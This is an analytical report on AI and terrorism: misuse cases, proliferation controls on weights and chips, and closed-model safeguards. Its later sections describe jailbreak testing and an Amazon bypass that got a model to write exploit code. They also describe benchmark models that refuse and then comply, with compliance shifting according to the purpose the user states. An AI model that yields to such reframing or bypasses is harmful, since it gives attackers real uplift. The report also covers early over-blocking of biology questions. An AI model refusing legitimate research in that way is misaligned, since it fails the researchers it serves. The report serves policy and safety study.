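Anthropic did not name the users. El Deeb, reporting for the Associated Press, notes that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen, and infers that they are seeking more sophisticated weapons. That is a reasonable guess based on geography, but Harisi (2026) presents it as fact in the headline *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons*. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources, since they had their own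 production capabilities. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though the Houthis already had an array of missiles and drones.

Whether the cell belonged to the Houthis affects what we can learn from the case. If it did, it had the support of a movement with territory, a foreign sponsor and years of experience with missiles. AI would then have saved labour for an already well-equipped organisation, and the case would be poor evidence of what a few people could do alone. If the cell was independent, the fact that it got as far as a test launch is much more striking.

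In either case, the claim about the team of engineers is the closest thing in the public record to AI supplying a missing skill, but it is a judgement about how much work the software represented. The rocket failed, and there is no public explanation of whether the software, the hardware or something else was at fault. Going back to the AI to ask what went wrong is just how Mitre imagined a "malicious mentor" would be used. It also revealed the failed test to Anthropic, which would not have happened with a privately run model.

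Anthropic described work on conventional weapons as one of several new categories of misuse. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the weapons cases came from China and Russia as well as Yemen, so not all of them should be attributed to non-state actors. El Deeb also mentions unnamed users who researched how to make biological weapons more deadly. That is evidence of interest, which Bostrom's argument requires, but not evidence that these users were close to having a weapon.

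### More than 30 plots

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, tracks cases in which people used AI for operational help with a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

The deaths "linked to" AI are deaths in attacks where somebody had used AI, and some or all of those people might have died anyway. For example, an attack would count if the attacker had asked a chatbot for directions to a target they had already chosen, even though this made little or no difference.

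The same uncertainty applies to individual cases. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, Indian investigators alleged that the main suspect had learned about making a device from YouTube and ChatGPT, according to CSIS. Even if the allegation is correct, the videos alone might have been enough. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* presents two North American cases as early warnings. Police called the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and a Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. Consulting a chatbot before an attack may give a gunman practical help, encouragement or nothing useful.

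Encouragement from chatbots is especially hard to assess. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He needed no technical advice to carry a crossbow, so if the chatbot contributed anything, it made him more willing to attack, an effect that studies of uplift do not measure.

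As chatbots become more common, they will turn up in more plots even if they have no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people plot an attack each year and 60 of them ask a chatbot practical questions because most people now do. If 90 of 100 did so a few years later, the number of plots involving AI would rise by half even though the total number of plots had stayed the same. The number of plots, their success rate and the number of victims would be better measures of AI's effect, though all three also depend on policing and politics.

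The tracker probably also misses many cases, because prosecutions reveal what suspects did only months or years later, and many plots never reach a court. Its count may therefore understate how often terrorists use AI, even though its death toll overstates how many deaths AI has caused.

Chat records could help show whether AI made a difference to an attack. The evidence would be most persuasive if an attacker was stuck, received a correct answer from the AI that they had failed to find elsewhere, and then got past the obstacle. If the attacker used a closed model, its developer may have a record of the conversation. Investigators would still have to judge whether the attacker would have solved the problem another way.

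### Efficiency or new abilities?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make the sceptical case in their May 2026 CTC Sentinel article. They ask what a technology allows terrorists to do in practice, which can differ both from what its designers intended and from what it appears able to do. A tool that gives confident but false answers may look useful to a bomb-maker but actually hinder them.

Two lists of the features that make a tool attractive to terrorists suggest that such tools tend to be cheap, easy to get, simple, reliable and adaptable. Nobody has properly tested either list, but the history of terrorism broadly fits them. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group with a working method takes a risk by trying a new one, since if it fails the group can lose money and members or be traced by the police.

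By this standard, generative AI does well on price and availability. Glazzard and colleagues accept that it makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and speeds up research on targets. But terrorists could already do both, and Glazzard and colleagues find little evidence that AI has produced new methods of attack or automated recruitment. More propaganda doesn't necessarily mean more recruits, because everybody else can produce more content too and people's attention is limited. They also point out that only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025, so the technology is less universal than it may seem in London or Washington. Boko Haram began in the part of Nigeria that borders Chad, so the movement's AI units, with their laptops and subscriptions from abroad, are a notable exception.

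The Islamic State's publications partly support the sceptics. Broekaert and Clarke found that the group's supporters started experimenting with generative AI around 2023, mainly for propaganda. After the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in March 2024, one supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. The bulletin set off an argument over whether jihadists could use tools trained on unbelievers' data, and supporters blurred the newsreader's face in later videos.

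In June 2025, the magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch declared AI a religious duty for every believer, then retracted the declaration. Its articles on AI showed a shallow grasp of the technology. One recommended asking a chatbot for halal business ideas, such as modest fashion.

This is reassuring up to a point, but magazines are written for supporters, and a group has good reason to keep its best methods out of them. According to Juelich's interviewees, Islamic State operatives were running private training sessions in Nigeria in the same period, so anyone who judged the organisation by its magazine would have underestimated it. Juelich's study, published two months after the sceptical article, is hard to reconcile with the view that terrorists have been slow to take up AI for anything except propaganda. It is much more consistent with the view that AI makes them more efficient,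 since the former members mostly described doing familiar things better.

Tech Against Terrorism replied to the sceptics in July 2026, agreeing with most of their reasoning but drawing the opposite conclusion. It argued that a capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed is cheap, easy to get and adaptable, and that anyone who runs it on their own hardware needs no account and leaves no records with a company. If terrorists prefer tools with these features, they should find such a model attractive.

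The reply is a good answer to the idea that terrorists' conservatism will keep them away from AI, but it is less convincing as a description of what they have done so far. Boko Haram's units used well-known chatbots through accounts and subscriptions, even though some of those accounts were blocked. Running a model privately takes technical skill, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most people have at home. Tech Against Terrorism accepts that size is an obstacle, but expects that someone will eventually offer such a model as an online service from a country that doesn't interfere, which would make it about as easy to use as an ordinary chatbot. Until then, a free or inexpensive chatbot that refuses some requests may still be the simpler option.

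In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They expect low-level attackers to become only modestly more competent, because untrained people often fail through panic, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot can help with only some of those problems. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, though it makes the worst ones more severe. Both pairs add that small gains can build up.

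How much a small gain matters depends on who gets it. Spread over about 20 years, the 43,000 deaths in the Boko Haram conflict would average a little over 2,000 a year. Suppose AI made the fighting 5 per cent deadlier. That would add more than 100 deaths every year, which is more than the total linked to all the cases in the tracker. The increase would probably not be detectable in the statistics, because the war's death toll varies from year to year.

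### Should AI companies worry more about guns and bombs?

Ryan Brobst, who wrote the Breaking Defense commentary, wants AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and he argues that better information could make such attacks much deadlier. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Islamic State's Paris attacks, which killed 130. He thinks the differences in death toll are largely due to knowledge, planning and logistics, and that AI can help with all three.

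The comparisons show how widely the results of conventional attacks vary, but they probably exaggerate what advice can do. Brobst says that the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training as well as written manuals. The Paris attackers had an organisation behind them, and a chatbot cannot supply trained accomplices who are willing to die. Still, Brobst's argument does not require AI to turn every small attack into a large one. Conventional attacks are so frequent that even a slight shift towards deadlier ones would kill many people.

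Safeguards against this kind of help are also harder to build. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a biological weapon more lethal, but millions want a manual translated or a vehicle repaired. Some of Boko Haram's requests were this ordinary, and a model that refused all such requests would also refuse many legitimate users. Brobst wants stricter limits on help with military manuals and replacement parts for weapons, which would affect fewer legitimate users. He also wants companies to work with the police to find suspicious accounts, even when no single question breaks the rules.

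Brobst has a strong case for giving conventional attacks more attention, because they are already happening and people can learn from them. It is less clear that they deserve equal attention, since a rarer kind of attack could do far more damage. One of his proposals, hiring more specialists in conventional terrorism, would at least not take staff away from biological risks, and large AI companies can presumably afford it.

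### Nine predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Juelich published a Belfer Center pre-mortem on the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI. In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. Casper and colleagues examine how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with nine predictions, meant to be falsifiable, about how the first such attack may occur.

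Writing the predictions down in advance is useful because almost any explanation can seem to have been obvious after a disaster. But they concern an event that had not happened when the four published them, so nobody can score them yet. The cases known so far do not help much in judging them, because Boko Haram's raids and the bombing in Delhi were conventional attacks, which fall outside the three categories.

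If a major attack does happen, the first dispute may be over whether AI enabled it or was merely present, which is also hard to determine for the plots in the tracker. Investigators would need seized devices or a developer's records of the conversations to check how the attackers obtained and used a model. To check claims about a company's mistakes, they would also need its internal documents, such as the results of safety tests before release. Courts and public inquiries can demand such records, but they often take years, and some of the evidence may stay secret.

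## Why is AI harder to contain than nuclear material?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon, mainly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and very few organisations can make either. An AI model's weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them can copy them in hours, and no authority can count the copies or collect them afterwards. The closest equivalent to uranium is the chips that train and run models, which governments are trying to control. Those controls can slow the development of new frontier models, but they do much less to stop a small group from running a model somebody has already published.

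### How nuclear controls work

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "fissile", meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Producing them takes large industrial plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread early, so governments concentrate on controlling the material and the equipment for making it.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The inspectors' work resembles an auditor's, because nuclear material does not multiply in storage:

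missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors find 85, they have to ask where the other five went. Real measurements contain errors, so a small gap does not prove theft. This method works only because removing uranium from a store leaves less in it.

These controls were weak at first. Carl Robichaud, who has spent more than a decade funding work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the early treaty was "more signal than barrier". India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporting countries to agree on a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only to buyers who accepted inspections. In the 1990s, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. Until then,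 inspectors had mostly checked what governments chose to declare. The agency then wrote stricter rules, but they apply only in the 140 states that have accepted them. Robichaud thinks a patient cheater would still probably succeed.

The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that controlling a scarce ingredient can work for decades, even with imperfect inspections. It is much weaker evidence about technologies that have no such ingredient.

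### What changes when the dangerous thing is a file

| | Fissile material | Published model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a second one | About as hard as the first | Almost free | Needs a highly specialised factory |
| Owner's stock after a theft | Smaller | Unchanged | Smaller |
| Detecting a transfer | Physical shipment of a radioactive substance | Looks like any large download | Physical shipment of ordinary-looking electronics |
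| Recall | Possible | Impossible | Possible if someone can find them |
| Civilian use | Overlaps partly with military use | Same model for both | Same chip for both |
| Holders | Few, and closely watched | Anyone who downloads them | Many, but most chips are in large data centres |

Inspectors can check for missing nuclear material by comparing the measured stock with the records, but this method can't detect the theft of an AI model. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the developer still has the original, so a later audit won't show that anything is missing. The developer may, however, notice the intrusion or unusual traffic.

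Each copy can also be copied. Suppose one person has a model and everyone who has it passes it to one new person each day. After ten days 1,024 people have it, and after 20 days more than a million do. If people shared ten kilograms of plutonium the same way, the total would still be ten kilograms.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that helping another country build a nuclear programme means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies are likely to notice. The agencies can also concentrate on a small number of nuclear states. AI development is far more dispersed and mostly private. By a count the paper cites, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

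Governments have also reversed nuclear proliferation. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in exchange for economic and security assistance. A developer cannot recall a published AI model in the same way, because downloaded copies will still work after it deletes the file from its website.

Civilian use separates AI from nuclear material less clearly. Klyman and Piliero argue that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose, which gives inspectors a clear line to enforce, and that AI has no such line. They are right about AI but overstate how clear the nuclear line is. Robichaud points out that the treaty lets states enrich uranium and extract plutonium for civilian programmes, so a state can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking the rules. Nuclear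 inspectors still know which plants to watch, whereas nobody has yet agreed which activities an equivalent agency for AI should watch.

### Copying 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that British and American testers examined in July 2026, shows how easily a large model can travel. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's announcement, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The published version stores most of them at four bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so:

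2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

The model download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, including some extra data that the format needs. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a speed available to many homes and offices, it would take about three and a half hours, of which the extra data accounts for about 20 minutes. A connection a tenth as fast would take about a day and a half. The files would fit on a two-terabyte drive. Robichaud puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost all of the expense is in making the first copy.

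Running the model is harder than storing it. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at any moment, under 4 per cent (NVIDIA, 2026). But the ones it uses change from one piece of text to the next, so the chips have to keep all of them in memory to run the model at a reasonable speed.

A user who posted a report on Moonshot AI's download page needed two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, to run a 1,560-gigabyte model. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server has only 1,128 gigabytes, while two have 2,256. Few individuals own hardware like this.

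However, the barrier is already getting lower. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* compresses most of the model to about two and a half bits per parameter, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up roughly 875 gigabytes and fit on one server instead of two. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, but someone who wants privacy may accept a slightly worse model that needs half the hardware.

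A group can also rent the servers instead of buying them. The rental company Vast.ai acknowledges in its guide *Kimi K3* that many teams can't afford to own such hardware, and offers it on demand. If, for illustration, one chip rented for $3 an hour, sixteen would cost $1,152 a day, and a group with $10,000 could run the model for more than a week. Renting would leave a customer account and a payment to trace, which a private download does not, but the rental company would not necessarily know what the customer was doing.

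The hardware limits how much work a group can do. In the user's report, Kimi K3 produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, which is faster than most people read. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or fewer than three for each request. The user expected better results from newer chips and different settings. Even so, two servers could give a small group a private adviser but could not run hundreds of fast agents. A shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to automated attacks on thousands of companies than to getting advice on a single project.

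### Chips as the nearest thing to uranium

Unlike weights, chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates their design. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips in large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are visible from space.

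That concentration is the basis of the best-known proposal for treating AI like a nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. In the data they cite, compute and performance on standard tests are more than 95 per cent correlated.

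Exporters measure nuclear shipments before and after transit, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar record for every high-end chip. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and buyers would report any resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Chips declared broken or obsolete would go through supervised disposal so nobody could quietly resell them.

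Chips, unlike uranium, could also transmit evidence of their location. One method is to time a chip's responses to signals from known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a response arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the response but could not make it travel faster than light. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and say this is enough to tell which country it is in. That precision would distinguish Texas from China, but not always Singapore from southern Malaysia.

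They also propose chips that need regular electronic permission to keep working, or that connect only to approved chips, which would make it difficult to assemble a secret cluster. They present these features as a way to supplement export controls and reduce smuggling, not eliminate it.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. For years, though, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is meant to close that gap. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

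The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply "significant volumes" of computing power to such companies. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, and those already serving these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements.

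American AI policy has been far less stable than the nuclear regime. The same document formally repeals a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that no one enforced.

Smuggling is a serious problem for these controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and shipments through Southeast Asia. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. This suggests that a buyer's American address does not reliably indicate who will use the chips.

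In a November letter, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. A month earlier, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). The letter does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong.

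These cases concern companies and a rival state, and the export rules have the same focus. The rules target Chinese companies seeking a significant volume of compute, and a lone attacker who rents 16 chips in Europe does not fit that description. Tracking chips more carefully might not find that person either. One inspection in the American prosecutions involved 2,107 servers. A system that tracked all but two of them would be 99.9 per cent accurate, but two servers of the right kind are enough to run Kimi K3. Satellites will not find two servers in an office building, although they can spot a secret training centre.

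Export controls may still affect small groups indirectly. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so controls that slow those companies also delay the models that criminals can download. But Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 under these controls, and said the model trailed only the strongest closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. By his measure, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but there is no way to observe what would have happened.

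### Why control over chips weakens with time

Physics limits how little plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, so engineers can improve a bomb's design but cannot keep halving the material it needs. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers find more efficient ways to train and run models. Better chips also make each calculation cheaper.

These savings multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today. If the compute required halves every year and the price of compute falls by a quarter, the cost each year is 37.5 per cent of the year before:

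cost after five years = $100 million × (0.5 × 0.75)^5 ≈ $740,000

At first, only a large company or a state could pay to develop a model with a given dangerous capability. Five years later, a criminal gang could too. Frontier developers would have much more powerful models by then, so chip controls might still be keeping rivals away from the frontier. But a terrorist group only needs a model that is good enough for its purpose, and the cost of reaching that level falls while the level itself stays the same.

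More compute can make models better while better methods let developers reach last year's results with less compute. The strong correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is consistent with both.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that was cheap to train and, according to *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), easy to run on local hardware. The paper argued that detecting misuse of such models, enforcing safeguards and verifying how people used them had already "gone out the window".

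They were right that a developer cannot monitor a privately run model, but they overstated how easy it is to run one. The leading open-weight models have since grown. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* charts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's largest model at 1.6 trillion. The best downloadable model therefore needs more hardware than before, even though any fixed level of ability needs less. Which trend matters more depends on whether an attacker needs the best model available or could manage with last year's.

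### Three levers and their critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers, compute security (which includes chip controls), information security and AI security. Information security means protecting model weights and important research from theft. AI security means stopping people from misusing models offered through a company's service, for example by verifying who customers are before giving them access to sensitive abilities.

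Their aims are more modest than the comparison with uranium suggests. They think it is implausible to protect model weights from the world's most capable intelligence agencies. Trying could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, who make up a large share of the staff at American AI companies. They want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction. They think publishing a model's weights could be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because it would give the model to everyone. They therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

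They think rival states could agree on this out of self-interest. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction because none of the three gained from letting terrorists have such weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure poorly guarded Soviet uranium and chemical weapons.

Critics think the nuclear model is wrong for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. AI has no such input. Export controls give customers a reason to develop substitutes, and China may eventually match the factories that now dominate chip production. The article argues that controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot stop it.

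The critics' best argument, which Kimi K3 supports, is that controlling a few leading companies and their chips will not keep dangerous abilities away from criminals if an open-weight model is good enough for them.

The article's other two arguments are less convincing when applied to small groups. One is that AI's value increases gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. That may be true of states, but an attack either works or fails, so a gradual improvement in general ability can abruptly change what an attacker can do. This happened when OpenAI's models began to solve AISI's hardest simulated network.

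AI is also a general-purpose technology, and only one of many things that make weapons easier to build. According to the article, more physics doctorates would have the same effect, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". But an anonymous user of a private model has no supervisor who might notice something wrong, as a doctoral student does.

AI Frontiers favors building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries use. Standards suit airlines and AI companies, which operate in public and want customers to trust them, but they do little to constrain someone who runs a downloaded model in secret.

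The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their controls will leak, and AI Frontiers accepts that controls can buy time. They still disagree about how valuable that time is, which depends on whether defenders use it to adapt.

### Biological and chemical weapons

AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear material in several ways. A small sample of a living organism can multiply, much as a file can be copied, and legitimate laboratories need many of the same materials and skills as a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no international agency to carry out inspections or enforce it. Governments and companies try to control access instead. Some laboratories must justify their need for hazardous organisms, and companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. Klyman and Piliero suggest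 that AI developers could assess risks in secure facilities before releasing a model, as some laboratories do before dangerous research.

The ingredients of chemical weapons have large civilian markets, so controls focus on particular substances and suspicious buyers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants, and the Australia Group, an informal association of countries, coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to restrict a few dangerous abilities and check who is asking for them. This can work on a closed service, but once people have downloaded a model, no supplier checks who is using it.

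Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, much as a carbon tax makes polluters pay for some of the harm they cause. Developers could reduce their tax by adding safeguards or restricting access. Pan and Cheng also want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540, the Security Council's rule on non-state actors, covers help from AI.

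Unlike export controls, the tax would give companies a reason to think before they publish a model. But officials would need to quantify each model's danger, and the trials in biology show how hard that is. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that the risks may be hard to measure precisely.

### Would restraint work as it did for the bomb?

There is also some reason for hope in nuclear history. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Robichaud argues that the main reason is political, because most governments that could have built a bomb decided that the costs outweighed the benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect their allies, states that cheated risked sanctions, and countries came to believe that respectable states did not seek such weapons.

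The incentives and threats that discourage states from acquiring nuclear weapons mostly do not work on terrorists. A government can offer an ally protection in exchange for giving up the bomb, but no government had anything comparable to offer Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted mass death. Threats work better against groups with territory, money or a foreign sponsor to lose, such as the Houthis, but they hardly work at all against an unknown individual.

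Advanced AI could also put the means to cause a catastrophe in far more hands. About two dozen countries have some ability to build a nuclear bomb but have not done so, so nearly three-quarters of capable states have held back. That rate of restraint is a success among states, but even a far higher rate would not be enough if millions of individuals had such means.

State restraint has helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, because fewer nuclear states mean fewer stockpiles to steal from. The equivalent for AI is restraint by developers, who are few enough to negotiate with and have reputations and businesses to protect. Robichaud hopes that norms of caution might take hold among them. However, the nuclear regime took about three decades and several shocks to become strong, whereas open-weight models now trail the most advanced models by months.

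Restraint by most developers would also achieve less than restraint by most states did. A country can build a bomb without giving one to anyone else, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives the model to everyone. If 20 developers could each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it private, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only about 12 per cent (0.9^20).

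## How do AI capabilities spread beyond their developers, and what can slow them?

A model's abilities can reach other people in four ways. The developer can release the weights openly, which involves no wrongdoing. If it keeps them private, customers can still misuse the model through the company's service, thieves can copy the weights, and rivals can train their own models on its answers.

A company can tighten the controls on its service within days if they turn out to be weak, but controls on open release have to work before publication because the developer can do very little afterwards.

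### Misuse of a closed service

The company that runs a closed model can read requests, refuse them and suspend accounts. Anthropic built an elaborate version of these controls for a model it launched in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

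Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days so its staff can look for attacks spread over many separate requests.

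At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, which still means many false alarms. If, for illustration, a service had a million sessions a day and ten were dangerous, a 5 per cent rate would mean 50,000 interventions a day, at most ten of them in dangerous sessions. No company could investigate them all or treat every flagged customer as a suspect. Passing the question to a weaker model is a mild response, so Anthropic can use it often.

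False alarms still hinder researchers. At first, Fable would not answer most questions about biology or chemistry. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but kept them for dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology.

The safeguards held up well in early tests, though not perfectly. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal "jailbreak", a technique that would get the model to answer a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks no company can rule out such techniques, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people using them.

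### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

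Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms in routine programming. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, adds that Anthropic began inviting security researchers to report further jailbreaks.

No government could withdraw an open-weight model in this way. It is unclear, though, whether this withdrawal made anyone safer. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones that stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have.

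Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since started drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak on how far it takes someone beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but companies would be rating their own failures, so governments will want to check the scores.

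### Who gets the stronger version?

The split between Fable and Mythos continues in the current versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Vetting lets a company help vaccine researchers without also helping strangers who falsely claim to be researchers.

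However, vetting can confirm who somebody is without revealing what they will do. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check on his credentials. Vetted users can also lose control of their accounts, and the NCSC has found attackers using illegally resold access to closed models. An unknown researcher at a small university in Kenya will probably find it harder to get approval than a large American company, even if their reasons are equally good.

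### What refusal tests measure

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of responses, and in another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

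Refusals made up 57 per cent of responses, and roughly another 10 per cent were answers that gave the user little or nothing of value. Tech Against Terrorism therefore warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating. A model that refuses nine requests but gives excellent help with the tenth may be more dangerous than one that answers all ten badly.

The safeguards were also uneven. Models refused about 80 per cent of the questions on explosives but only about a third of those in three other weapons categories. With the technical content unchanged, models complied with 17 to 42 per cent of requests, depending on the purpose the user stated. This suggests that many safeguards respond more to how a request sounds than to what the answer would enable.

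The averages do not describe what most people would experience, because the most popular chatbots are closed and only four of the 27 models were. Someone had already removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Among the other 25, whether a model was open did not predict how it behaved. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind.

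Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked only single questions, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified. The results are a floor on what the models will provide, but not on what terrorists could achieve, because graders judged the text and nobody tried to use it. In Active Site's trial, novices had models with no safety filters and still mostly failed.

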